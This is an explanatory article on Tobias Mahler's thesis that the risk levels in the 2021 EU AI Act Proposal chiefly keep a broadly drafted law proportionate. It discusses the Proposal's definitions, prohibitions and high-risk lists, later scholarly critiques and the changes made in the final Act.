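# Mahler's analysis of the risk-based approach in the EU AI Act proposal

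## The 2021 draft AI Act and the idea of regulating by risk level

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU body that drafts legislation, published a draft on 21 April 2021, which lawyers usually call the Proposal. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the final law in 2024. Both texts sort AI systems by how risky they are. A few uses are illegal, a larger group of "high-risk" systems must meet detailed requirements before anyone may sell or use them, and most other AI systems face few or no new duties. The Commission called this a risk-based approach.

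In *Between Risk Management and Proportionality*, the Oslo law professor Tobias Mahler argued that the Proposal's risk levels mostly keep a very broadly drafted law proportionate. He doubted that their main purpose was risk management, although at first sight the Proposal seems to identify the dangers of AI, rank them and set rules to reduce them. His argument depends on what risk management and proportionality mean, and on the details of the Proposal's text. He dated the article 30 September 2021, five months after the Proposal came out, and the *Nordic Yearbook of Law and Informatics* published it in March 2022.

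### Risk, risk management and proportionality

Safety regulators use "risk" to mean the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. When both can be expressed as numbers, analysts often multiply them, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing €1 million and a 1-in-10 chance of losing €10,000 both give an expected loss of €1,000. Much of what worries people about AI is hard to quantify this way. There is no agreed monetary value for a wrongful rejection by a hiring algorithm, for example, so its severity has to be judged rather than calculated. Article 3 of the Proposal contains 44 numbered definitions but does not define "risk". The closest the Proposal comes to a definition is in Article 7, under which the Commission would compare risks by their "severity and probability of occurrence".

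Risk management means dealing with risks in a set order. An organisation first settles the context, meaning what system it is looking at, whose interests are at stake and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how serious each harm is, and evaluates the results against the level of risk it accepts. It must treat risks above that level, for example by redesigning the system, adding a safeguard or giving up the activity. Some risk nearly always remains, so the organisation keeps watching and repeats the process when conditions change. A company that makes software for ranking job applicants might notice that the software could mark down women, measure how often it does so on test data, decide that this is too often, retrain the model and measure again.

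Legislative proportionality, set out in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, limits the content and form of EU action to what is necessary to achieve the aims of the EU's treaties. A regulation has to suit its aim, and the lawmaker should choose a lighter measure if it would achieve that aim equally well. The EU's Court of Justice can annul a law that fails this test. A law can pass without any analysis of probabilities, and even a careful risk analysis doesn't guarantee that it will.

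In Recital 87 of the 2021 draft AI Act (recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles that give the reasons for it), the European Commission declared that the Proposal "does not go beyond what is necessary". In the *Explanatory Memorandum* accompanying the draft, the Commission called the Proposal proportionate "since it follows a risk-based approach" and burdens only those AI systems that are likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights. Other systems would face at most light transparency duties.

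### Where the risk levels came from

Germany's Data Ethics Commission had published a set of risk levels eighteen months before the Proposal. The federal government set up this expert body in July 2018 and gave it a year to recommend rules for data, algorithms and AI. In its final opinion, the Data Ethics Commission (2019) proposed what it called risk-adapted regulation, in which requirements become stricter as the potential for harm grows, and illustrated it as a pyramid with five levels.

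| Level | Potential for harm | Regulatory response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |
| 4 | Serious | In addition to the measures below, constant oversight, for example through a live interface for the regulator |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition to the measures below, approval before use |
| 2 | Some | Measures such as transparency duties, a published risk assessment and later checks |
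| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |

A system's level would depend on the likelihood and severity of harm. For severity, the Data Ethics Commission considered the rights affected, the number of people affected, the damage to each person and the damage to society as a whole, which it thought could be much greater than the sum of the individual damages. Likelihood would depend on features of the system, such as how large a part the algorithm plays in a decision and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. It could also matter whether the state or a private company operates the system, and how much market power that company has.

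The German experts did not sort systems by risk themselves, but wanted the legislator to develop criteria that would work for every system. The criteria would be set out in an EU regulation with general requirements, and sector-specific laws would add the detail. The experts wanted the rules to cover all algorithmic systems, of which they considered AI only one type.

The European Commission started with a simpler plan. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation document of 19 February 2020, aimed to promote AI and address the risks of certain uses. It mentioned the German five-level scheme in passing, among other national initiatives, but divided applications into only two classes, high-risk and everything else. According to the summary in Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, an application would be high-risk only if it met two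 criteria. It had to belong to a high-risk sector, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and a future law would list these sectors exhaustively. Its intended use also had to be likely to raise significant risks. Software that books hospital appointments would meet the first criterion but normally not the second. High-risk applications would have to pass a mandatory conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before they reached the market.

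The consultation drew 1,215 contributions. Most respondents favoured a risk-based approach, which the European Commission reported they thought "a better option than blanket regulation of all AI systems". Most also asked for a narrow definition of AI, but the Commission did not adopt one. The Commission then compared policy options ranging from a voluntary labelling scheme to a law with mandatory requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk. It chose an option in between, with binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, because it reasoned that this would protect people while minimising compliance costs. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, gave a negative opinion on the first version of the assessment and approved a revised one only a month before publication.

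### What the Proposal contained

The phrase "risk-based approach", which is central to Mahler's article, comes from Recital 14 of the proposal. The European Commission wrote that "a clearly defined risk-based approach should be followed" to achieve "a proportionate and effective set of binding rules". This approach should fit the rules to the "intensity and scope" of the risks that AI systems can create. On this basis, the Commission proposed three kinds of rule: prohibitions, requirements for high-risk AI systems, and transparency duties for certain systems. The passage appears almost word for word in the final law as Recital 26.

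These rules apply only to AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines by two conditions. The developer must have used at least one technique listed in Annex I, and the software must be able, for objectives set by humans, to generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. The second condition excludes little, because people act on the output of most useful software. The scope of the definition therefore depends largely on Annex I. Its long list includes machine learning, including deep learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. Read literally, the definition covers a tax adviser's program made of hand-written rules and a simple regression that predicts next month's sales.

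This breadth was partly deliberate. The European Commission wanted a definition "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", and Article 4 would have allowed it to amend the list as techniques changed. The member states were less happy with the breadth, and by November 2021 the Council of the EU (2021) was redrafting the definition to exclude traditional software that people do not normally regard as AI.

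The draft also has a wide territorial reach. Article 2 covers providers anywhere in the world who sell into the EU, users inside the EU, and providers and users elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. The law does not cover systems exclusively for military purposes. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

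#### Prohibited practices

Article 5 has four prohibitions. Two concern manipulation, with one banning subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and the other banning the exploitation of weaknesses that come with age or disability. Both apply only where the practice causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. A third bans public authorities from social scoring, meaning rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality, where the score leads to disadvantages that are disproportionate or arise in an unrelated context.

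The last prohibition is on police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, for example live face recognition on street cameras. It has three exceptions:

- the search for specific victims of crime, including missing children;
- the prevention of a terrorist attack or of an imminent threat to life;
- the pursuit of people suspected of certain offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

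Even then, the police would normally need permission in advance from a judge or an independent authority, and they would have to consider how serious, probable and large the harm would be if they did not use the system. But the European Commission based the prohibitions in general more on values than on probabilities. Recital 15 justifies them on the grounds that the banned practices conflict with human dignity, equality, democracy and other EU principles.

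#### High-risk AI systems

Most of the Proposal deals with high-risk AI systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. The first is based on existing product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the laws in Annex II, and if that law already requires an outside body to check the product. These laws cover products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. The classification applies to the AI system and not to the product as a whole. Under Recital 31, a medical device can be medium-risk under the rules for medical devices while the AI inside it is high-risk under the Proposal.

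The other route is a list of stand-alone uses in Annex III, under eight headings: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Under each heading the annex names particular uses, such as screening job applications or scoring creditworthiness. A provider therefore finds its system's class by comparing the system's intended purpose with the lists, not by calculating a risk.

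Probability and severity do matter when the Commission wants to add to Annex III. Article 7 allows it to add a use only within the eight areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as that from systems already on the list. The Commission would have to consider eight criteria, including harm already known to authorities, the number of people a system could affect, their ability to opt out, and how easily the result could be reversed.

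High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. The provider must show that a system meets these requirements before it goes on the market. For most uses in Annex III, the provider may do so through its own internal checks.

One of the requirements is risk management in the ordinary sense. Article 9, which *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* describes as the draft's key provision on the subject, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life. They must identify and analyse known and foreseeable risks, evaluate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, include any risks that monitoring reveals after the sale, and take measures in response. They should first remove risks through design as far as possible, then control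 those they cannot eliminate, and finally inform users and, where appropriate, train them. The residual risk must be acceptable, and the provider must tell users about it. Article 9 does not specify who decides what is acceptable, or by what standard.

All of this begins only after classification. If a system is on neither list, its provider has no duty under Article 9, regardless of what an assessment of that system would have found. In Recital 82, the European Commission pointed to the EU's general product safety directive as a "safety net" for such products.

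#### Transparency duties and voluntary codes

Article 52 adds disclosure duties for systems that carry a particular risk of manipulation. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, or when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them into categories from biometric data. Anyone who uses AI to make realistic but artificial images, audio or video must disclose that the content is artificial, with exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement and freedom of expression. Article 69 provides for voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems outside the high-risk class. Providers of these systems may choose to follow the high-risk requirements, and may add commitments on matters such as environmental sustainability or accessibility for people with disabilities.

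### The risk pyramid

The European Commission's explanatory memorandum distinguished three groups of AI uses: those with unacceptable risk, high risk, and low or minimal risk. When the Commission presented the Proposal to the public, it drew four levels as a pyramid. Unacceptable risk, at the tip, covers the practices prohibited by Article 5. High-risk systems come next and are subject to the requirements and the conformity assessment. Below them is limited risk, which includes systems such as chatbots, whose users should know that they are talking to a machine. Minimal risk forms the base. The Commission gave spam filters and AI in video games as examples, and it expected the great majority of AI systems to belong there, free of new obligations.

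Like the German diagram, this one has a ban at the top and no special rules at the bottom, but it has four levels instead of five and no equivalent of the live interface for regulators. Legal scholars soon used the four levels to describe the law itself. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, refer to the Proposal's "four-level taxonomy" of AI-related risks.

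## Mahler's argument of 2021–2022: the risk levels limit an over-broad law

Mahler counted 344 uses of "risk" in the Proposal itself, and its annexes, impact assessment and explanatory memorandum contain many more. The Proposal's declared aim is to manage the risks of AI systems used in the EU. Article 7 requires the Commission to compare risks before it adds a use to Annex III, and Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce risks. Much of the Proposal is "risk-based" in some sense, but the Commission called only one element the "clearly defined risk-based approach". Mahler wanted to separate that element from the others and to find out whether the Commission had applied the concept of risk consistently.

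Mahler's argument concerns the use of risk levels as thresholds. Once a system belongs to a level, the rules attached to that level apply to it. Other scholars have since discussed particular pages of Mahler's article, among them Gustavo Gil Gasiola of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, a 2025 analysis of the final AI Act. In Gasiola's account, a provider asks whether its product is an AI system within the law's scope and, if so, which risk level it belongs to. Both answers determine which other rules apply, so Gasiola describes the levels as an adjustment to the law's scope, which is close to Mahler's own conclusion.

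### The lawmaker as risk manager

Mahler found the Commission's approach less rigorous than it looked. He accepted that "at some level" the Commission was doing what a safety engineer does, in that it identified AI as a source of harm, distinguished levels of risk and proposed a legal treatment for each. He also accepted that one could see this as an attempt to make law more rationally.

The weak spot is the analysis of each harm's likelihood and severity. The Commission's impact assessment refers to scenarios assessed for risk. But Mahler (2025) later observed in *Risk Narrative* that it contains no formal risk tables or quantified estimates of probability and severity, which would normally be expected in a structured risk assessment. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, cite Mahler's original article on the same gap and add that the Commission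 has still not presented a method for calculating risk, even in its recent guidelines.

A risk assessment can be careful without numbers. The Commission stated in the impact assessment that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights, and Gasiola and colleagues count Mahler among the scholars who question whether anyone can quantify such harms. But a careful qualitative assessment would need criteria that outsiders can apply themselves, and Mahler wrote in 2025 that even the criteria in Article 7, though relevant, do not amount to a systematic method that others could verify.

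#### Abstract and concrete risk assessment

Gasiola cites pages 253 and 254 of Mahler's article for the distinction between abstract and concrete risk assessments, which explains much of how the levels work. The lawmaker makes an abstract assessment in advance for a whole class of systems, based on general features, without knowing how a particular product works or where a customer will install it. This assessment must also be general because a law should treat people in the same position equally. A concrete assessment deals with one system in its context, and the company responsible for the system usually makes it.

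Classification under the Proposal rests almost entirely on abstract assessment. The Commission judged that software for screening job applications is, as a class, risky enough for Annex III. As Gasiola points out, a company with unusually harmless screening software could not have used a concrete assessment to contest this. Its own assessment under Article 9 would come later and affect only how it complied with the high-risk requirements. The bans on manipulation are a partial exception, since they apply only where a practice causes harm or is likely to, and somebody has to establish that case by case.

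An abstract assessment will cover some harmless products because they belong to a listed class and miss some dangerous ones because they don't. A risk manager would want to correct both errors once information about the individual product is available. The Proposal has no procedure for doing so at the classification stage, except that the Commission may add new uses to the list.

#### The top of the scale

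The prohibitions fit awkwardly into a graded scale. Article 5 lists certain practices and bans them, without setting up a category of "unacceptable risk". Gasiola makes this point about the final Act, citing page 250 of Mahler's article. A ban doesn't legally need a risk level to work. Gasiola nevertheless thinks that lawyers should read the level into the Act, so that every AI system has a place in the classification. That would make the classification tidier, but it is not evidence that the Commission measured the risks of these practices and found them too high.

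It is also somewhat unclear what the scale classifies, because Article 5 prohibits AI "practices" while Article 6 classifies AI "systems". Gasiola, citing page 266 of the article, suggests that the wording may mean the law bans a way of using AI rather than the software itself, but he finds the line unclear. For example, the same face recognition software could be a lawful high-risk system in one setting and part of a prohibited practice when the police run it live on street cameras. If the top level contains conduct and the level below it contains products, the pyramid does not place every AI system on a single scale.

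### The breadth of the definition

Mahler argues that the risk levels limit an over-broad law. The Proposal defines AI to include so much software that the law threatened to regulate far more than anyone wanted. De Vries, in *Introduction to the De lege Yearbook 2021*, recalls a well-known joke about the term: a company calls its product AI when raising money, machine learning when hiring and statistics when building it. Annex I of the Proposal would cover the product under any of these names.

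A law with that scope and no risk levels would have been what Mahler called a blanket regulation of all AI. He thought it might have placed excessive obligations on AI producers and users, and so disproportionately held back systems that are useful to society and profitable to make. Gasiola cites page 267 of Mahler's article on the difficulty with the definition, and writes that the impact assessment rejected burdening every system that meets the definition, whatever its risk, as disproportionate.

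The Commission could instead have narrowed the definition of AI, as the Council soon tried to do. This would have helped the seller of a hand-written tax program, but the law would still have needed some further filter. Any plausible definition of AI would include machine learning, which is used in both trivial and dangerous products, and a definition that names techniques does little to distinguish between their uses. The problem Mahler identified would therefore have remained even with a much shorter Annex I.

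Mahler concluded that the aim and utility of the risk-based approach are "not primarily to manage risk but instead to ensure legislative proportionality". He called this a paradox, since a reader would expect a risk-based approach to be mainly about controlling risk.

Earlier EU laws make the conclusion less surprising. Gasiola, again citing Mahler, mentions product safety rules and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as acts that used risk to decide which duties apply. Under the GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment only if its use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. The organisation judges that risk itself, whereas the Proposal sets risk levels in advance through lists. Mahler had advised the Commission in 2020 on another such law, the Digital Services Act for online platforms. In 2023 he told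 a workshop that several recent EU laws are labelled "risk-based" although their approaches vary, according to the University of Oslo's *Invited talk in PriTEM workshop, March 22-23, 2023, by Tobias Mahler*.

### A spam filter and a tool that ranks job applicants

An email spam filter and a tool that ranks job applicants illustrate what the risk levels change. The filter learns from past messages which new ones to move to the junk folder, and the ranking tool reads applications for an employer. Both use machine learning to produce outputs that affect what happens next, so both are AI systems under the Proposal.

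If the EU had applied the high-risk requirements to all AI, both providers would have had to meet every one of them, from risk management and documentation to the conformity assessment before release. This is demanding but understandable for the ranking tool, because people could lose out on jobs through a flaw in it and never learn why. It looks absurd for the spam filter, because users can open the junk folder and see what the filter has done. A small firm might stop offering a spam filter altogether.

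Under the Proposal, the ranking tool is high-risk because Annex III lists the screening of job applications under employment. Its provider must meet all those requirements. The spam filter is on neither list, so its provider has no high-risk duties. The final Act treats spam filters the same way. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists them among the applications with minimal or no rules.

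So far the result agrees with common sense about risk, but the providers reached it by looking at a list, and a calculation could have given a different result. All the figures in the following table are invented, including the prices of the harms. The harm occurs when the spam filter causes an important message to be missed, or when the ranking tool wrongly rejects a suitable applicant.

| Invented case | Probability of harm per person per year | Severity | Expected harm per person | People affected | Total expected harm | Class under the Proposal |
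|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 1 in 100 | €500 | €5 | 1,000,000 | €5 million | No high-risk duties |
| Ranking tool | 1 in 50 | €10,000 | €200 | 5,000 | €1 million | High-risk |
| Ranking tool after improvement | 1 in 5,000 | €10,000 | €2 | 5,000 | €10,000 | High-risk |

Before the improvement, the ranking tool is forty times as harmful as the spam filter for each person affected, but the spam filter does five times as much harm in total. A regulator who classified by calculation would have to choose between these two measures. The Proposal avoids the choice because its classification doesn't depend on either figure. After the improvement, the ranking tool is less harmful on both measures, but it is still high-risk because its intended purpose has not changed. Gasiola and colleagues describe a related difficulty with probability, which can be tiny for a single interaction with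 a system and large over a year of use by many people.

The example shows how an individual product gets its class. It doesn't show that the Commission drew up the list arbitrarily, since tools that rank applicants may well be riskier than spam filters on average. There are also other reasonable ways to compare risks than multiplying probability by severity, which can give a low score to a catastrophic but very unlikely harm. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the final Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the lawmaker picks out uses that could do grave harm and considers probability only afterwards. In the invented figures, a wrongful rejection is twenty times as severe as a lost message, both before and after the improvement, so someone who ranks by severity would agree with the Proposal in all three cases. That weakens the charge that the classification has nothing to do with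 risk. Mahler's point about the missing analysis still stands, because the Commission did not set out a severity-first method either.

### Whether limiting the law is itself risk management

The levels could keep the law from covering too much and still have risk management as their main purpose, because deciding which risks deserve attention is part of managing them. Gasiola and colleagues read the final Act this way. On their account, prohibitions avoid risk, the high-risk requirements reduce it, and the lawmaker accepts the risk from other systems by setting no rules for them, because the burden of regulation would outweigh the benefit. Avoidance, reduction and acceptance are all standard responses in risk management. Gasiola and colleagues think the AI Act both regulates risks and uses risk to keep the regulation proportionate, and they see no conflict between the two.

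Mahler's position answers part of this well. The requirements, not the sorting into levels, make systems safer, and they could exist without the levels. If the EU had imposed them on all AI, the ranking tool would have had to meet the same standards, and job applicants would have had the same formal protection. Only the makers of spam filters and similar products would have faced extra burdens. Compared with equally strict uniform rules, the levels therefore mostly remove unnecessary burdens. The prohibitions don't change this comparison, because Article 5 can ban a practice without relying on a risk level.

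Uniform rules that were just as strict were never very likely, however. Requirements that had to be bearable for every spam filter would probably have been much milder, including for the ranking tool. Authorities would also have had to spread their inspectors over a vast number of harmless products. The levels may therefore allow the EU to be strict with dangerous uses, which would indirectly help to manage risk. How much they help depends on whether the lists include the right uses, and the Commission's thin analysis makes that hard to judge.

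Mahler's sentence about "aim and utility" also combines two claims that need different evidence. His case about utility, meaning what the risk levels do, is strong. Anyone can test it by checking a system against Articles 3, 5 and 6 to see which duties no longer apply. The claim about aim concerns what the Commission was trying to achieve, and a provision's effect is only indirect evidence of that.

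Direct evidence also suggests that proportionality was a deliberate purpose, since the Commission defended its approach on that ground in both the explanatory memorandum and the impact assessment. In *Risk Narrative*, Mahler added that people had worried about over-regulation from the start of the drafting, partly because of the broad definition and partly because European developers compete with American and Chinese ones. But under Recital 14, the rules should be "proportionate and effective", and effective AI rules reduce AI's risks. Mahler himself wrote that the Proposal explicitly aims to manage those risks. The documents support the view that the Commission wanted its risk levels to serve both purposes, but they don't establish that it cared more about proportionality, as "primarily" would require if the word refers to intent.

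The White Paper and the German Data Ethics Commission's opinion had both sorted uses by risk before Annex I existed. Both seem to have started from the idea that a general law on such technology would have to treat different uses differently. This order of events also suggests that it is too simple to say the Commission wrote a sweeping definition and then needed the risk levels to limit it. Mahler's wording is compatible with this, since he asked what problem the approach solves and offered his answer as a suggestion.

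Mahler's reading affects how one should judge the lists. Leaving a dangerous use out of Annex III is a plain failure if the risk levels are meant to manage risk, but there is much less reason to object if, as Mahler argues, they are meant to keep the law proportionate by limiting what it regulates.

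## Critics and the final Act, 2021–2024

Most of the lawyers who criticised the EU's risk levels between 2021 and 2024 were writing about the Proposal or the AI Act rather than Mahler's analysis. Their criticisms are still relevant to his conclusion, because keeping the law proportionate can hardly be the main use of levels that fail to do so. The EU's lawmakers also changed several of the provisions his argument relied on before adopting the Act.

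### Levels set by the lawmaker

Dunn and De Gregorio, in *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a workshop paper of June 2022, compared who assesses risk under the Proposal and two other EU digital laws. Under the GDPR, the organisation that handles personal data assesses the risk and chooses its own safeguards, which they call a bottom-up approach. The Digital Services Act is a hybrid because it sorts online services into four tiers but requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce their own risks. The Proposal is top-down. The lawmaker assesses the risk and leaves providers little discretion, even over the risk management that Article 9 requires.

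Gellert (2021) had made the same comparison with data protection law in *The role of the risk-based approach in the General data protection Regulation*. Gasiola cites Gellert on the central sorting of risks and for the objection that it conflicts with the precautionary principle, because systems at the lowest level face no mandatory minimum. Under that principle, lawmakers should err on the side of caution when the risks of a new technology are uncertain.

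Dunn and De Gregorio nevertheless concluded that all three laws share the aim of proportionality. In their view, risk-based regulation exists to match duties to risks and so avoid overburdening companies. Their view is close to Mahler's, except that he found it paradoxical for a risk-based approach to serve mainly proportionality, which is not a paradox on their account. They also conceded that risk levels set by the legislator are rigid and leave less room than the GDPR to fit the measures to the particular risk. A company with an unusually safe product could therefore get a less proportionate result under the Proposal than under a law that let it assess its own risks.

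Edwards (2022), in *Expert opinion*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, went further and called the Act's risk-based nature "illusory and arbitrary". She objected that no criteria open to outside review justify the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, which she saw as political compromises made at one moment. The Council's draft of November 2021, for example, added insurance and digital critical infrastructure to the high-risk list with little or no explanation, but not emotion recognition, which many people consider unscientific. She argued that if nobody knows why the present entries are on the list, it will be very hard to make a case under Article 7 for adding new ones. She wanted the law to state criteria for the original list too, perhaps those in Article 7.

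According to Edwards, the Commission answered that fixed lists create certainty, because providers need only check whether their system is on one. She accepted that companies could game a criteria-based test if they applied it themselves, and that using outside auditors would take time and money.

Edwards was attacking the Act, but her point also complicates Mahler's reading. Even if the risk levels serve mainly to limit the law, they can't do that well without some of the risk analysis that Mahler found missing. A burden is proportionate only if there is a good reason to impose it on a particular product, and here the reason is supposed to be risk. Without reviewable criteria, a provider whose product is on the list cannot tell whether the burden is justified.

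Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, applied this kind of test to the adopted Act. He agrees with Mahler about the aim, since he describes risk-based regulation as a technique for keeping duties proportionate, but he thinks important parts of the Act miss it. His main objections are these:

- The Act concentrates on the harm that AI may do and gives too little weight to its benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify some risks by the benefit to patients, and Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act does.
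- The lawmakers had little empirical evidence for the categories they chose.
- The categories are closed lists, with no general case-by-case assessment of risk.
- The definition of AI is too broad, and simple, predictable software in a listed area can face the same requirements as machine learning.

Ebers himself qualifies the first objection by noting that Article 7 of the Act requires the Commission to consider a system's likely benefits when it adds to the high-risk list. He wants benefits to be a separate test instead of one factor among many. Ebers acknowledges support for his study from CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, which have an interest in lighter duties, but he states that the views are his own. He also criticises the Act for regulating too little in some areas, which one would not expect from a simple industry brief.

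### What the levels leave to national law

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) raises a more basic difficulty for the proportionality reading, which concerns the effect of EU law on national law. When an EU law fully harmonises a field, member states must set aside their own conflicting rules and accept products that comply with the EU's. The extent of the field depends on what the law covers, even where it imposes no duties.

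The Proposal covers the sale and use of all AI systems, but nearly all its duties apply only to a much smaller group of them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call this an "unusual misalignment". EU product laws of this type normally apply their requirements to every product they cover and vary only the strictness of compliance checks. They don't usually harmonise areas in which they impose no requirements.

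It seemed clear to them that a member state that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems sold there, or to require that those systems be accessible to people with disabilities, would have to rely on narrow exceptions in the EU treaties and get the Commission's approval. This would apply even to a spam filter, although the Proposal itself sets no such requirements for one.

The Proposal's effect on national rules about the use of AI was less certain. Recital 1 was intended to stop member states from restricting use unless the law explicitly allowed the restriction. The Proposal could have been read as harmonising only some aspects of use, such as transparency. The Court of Justice had read an EU directive in a similar way in a case brought by the tobacco company Philip Morris, holding that countries remained free to adopt stricter packaging rules. But that directive expressly covered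 only "certain aspects" of packaging and expressly let countries go further on some points. The Proposal had no general clause of this kind, only one preserving other duties on the users of high-risk systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore could not tell whether France would have to give up its transparency rules for public-sector algorithms outside the high-risk class.

Even if such national rules survived, companies could challenge them in court as barriers to trade, and the state would have to justify them. The result could be what Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call a "cliff edge", where high-risk systems face detailed EU rules, systems just below the high-risk threshold face almost none, and member states can do little about it.

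This matters for Mahler's thesis because legislative proportionality limits EU action as a whole, including its effect on national governments. The risk levels reduce what the law requires of companies, but not what it takes away from member states. If anything, they make that loss more noticeable, since it is greatest where the EU has displaced national rules without adding its own.

Gasiola replies in a footnote that the mismatch is a feature of the risk-based approach, because it is how the approach achieves proportionality. This correctly explains why the duties are narrower than the scope. But Gasiola concedes in the same footnote that the broad scope is a problem for harmonisation and for the powers left to member states, so the reply doesn't answer the point about national law.

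A law that covered only the prohibited practices, the high-risk uses and the few systems with transparency duties would have spared the makers of spam filters just as well, and it would have left member states more freedom to regulate everything else. The wider scope mostly adds a uniform market, in which a company can sell any AI system across the EU without meeting different rules in each country. That is a legitimate aim of EU law, and one can defend the wide scope as necessary for it, but this defence does not depend on the risk levels. Mahler's thesis therefore holds for burdens on companies but is much weaker as an account of whether the law as a whole is proportionate.

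The final Act eased the problem only in places. Recital 1 is still meant to prevent national restrictions that the Act does not explicitly authorise. Article 2(11) does authorise rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had been especially worried about challenges from companies in this area. The Act also requires providers, and the organisations that use AI systems, to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. This duty applies at every risk level, but it does little to fill the gap in regulation below the high-risk category.

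### How much risk reduction is enough

Another question of proportionality is how far the provider of a high-risk system must go in reducing risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, build on Mahler's point that a law with such a broad definition must avoid disproportionate burdens. They note that he did not directly address Article 9(4) of the Proposal, which required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. They consider this standard unworkable because one more test or safeguard is always possible and the text makes no allowance for cost.

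The phrase was already used in EU law on medical devices, with an explanation that manufacturers need not reduce a risk so far that they worsen the balance between benefit and risk. The Commission left this explanation out of the Proposal. In 2010 it had objected to an international standard that allowed makers of medical devices to consider cost. After the standard changed, an industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that a very strict rule can encourage companies to hide how they actually decide.

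In the invented example of the applicant-ranking tool, the improved tool caused an expected harm of €10,000 a year. Suppose a further safeguard would halve that harm but cost €200,000 a year. On a literal reading of "as far as possible", the provider must add it and then look for further safeguards.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, as in negligence law, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of a precaution and any loss of usefulness. They accepted that courts rarely do this with exact numbers, and that companies might weigh these factors in their own favour. The British safety standard "as low as reasonably practicable" helps guard against this by excusing only measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The €200,000 safeguard would probably be excused, if one accepts that money can measure the harm of a wrongful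 rejection. They also wanted regulators and affected groups to have a say in which risks are acceptable, since engineers have no special authority to decide how much discrimination society should tolerate.

The adopted Article 9 partly addresses the criticism. Providers must now eliminate or reduce the risks they have identified as far as "technically feasible", a phrase the European Parliament proposed in 2023. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information, a limit the Council proposed. The measures must be "appropriate and targeted". As in the Proposal, the remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act does not set the standard for acceptability. Lawmakers dropped two of the Parliament's other proposals, which would have required providers to weigh measures against the system's benefits and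 to involve outside experts where relevant.

Technical feasibility does not limit cost, and the €200,000 safeguard is technically feasible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that the phrase would be practicable only if read together with requirements of reasonableness elsewhere in the article. The adopted text contains some of these requirements, so a provider can argue that it has done enough, but it has no clear rule about where to stop. The risk levels cannot solve this, because they only decide who has to comply with Article 9. Classification therefore matters more, since a company whose system is classified as high-risk takes on a duty with no definite limit.

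### The new definitions

The member states and the Parliament replaced the definition of AI that much of Mahler's argument relied on, and removed the list of techniques in Annex I. Under Article 3(1) of the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The wording largely follows the OECD's definition.

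The word "infers" is important because, according to Recital 12, the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The tax adviser's program of hand-written rules, which was an AI system under a literal reading of the Proposal, should therefore usually fall outside the Act. But the recital includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, so a more sophisticated expert system for tax law could still be covered.

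Ebers thinks the new definition still covers almost all software, because it sets no minimum level of autonomy and doesn't require a system to adapt. His claim seems too strong, given what Recital 12 excludes. He is right, however, that the definition remains very broad, and Gasiola agrees that it doesn't separate risky applications from harmless ones.

Mahler's thesis therefore still holds under the new definition. A spam filter that has learned from past messages infers how to sort new ones, so it is an AI system under both the old definition and the new one. The same is true of software that recommends films or controls opponents in a video game. The risk levels are still needed to exempt these systems from the high-risk requirements. Lawmakers could have made the levels unnecessary only by defining AI by its dangerous uses, and that definition would then have served the same purpose as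 the high-risk list.

The revision slightly changes the explanation for the risk levels. They must result mainly from the decision to write one general law for a technology with so many uses, since lawmakers still needed them after improving the drafting. Before the revision, one could have taken the levels as a remedy for bad drafting, because the definition Mahler wrote about was unusually broad.

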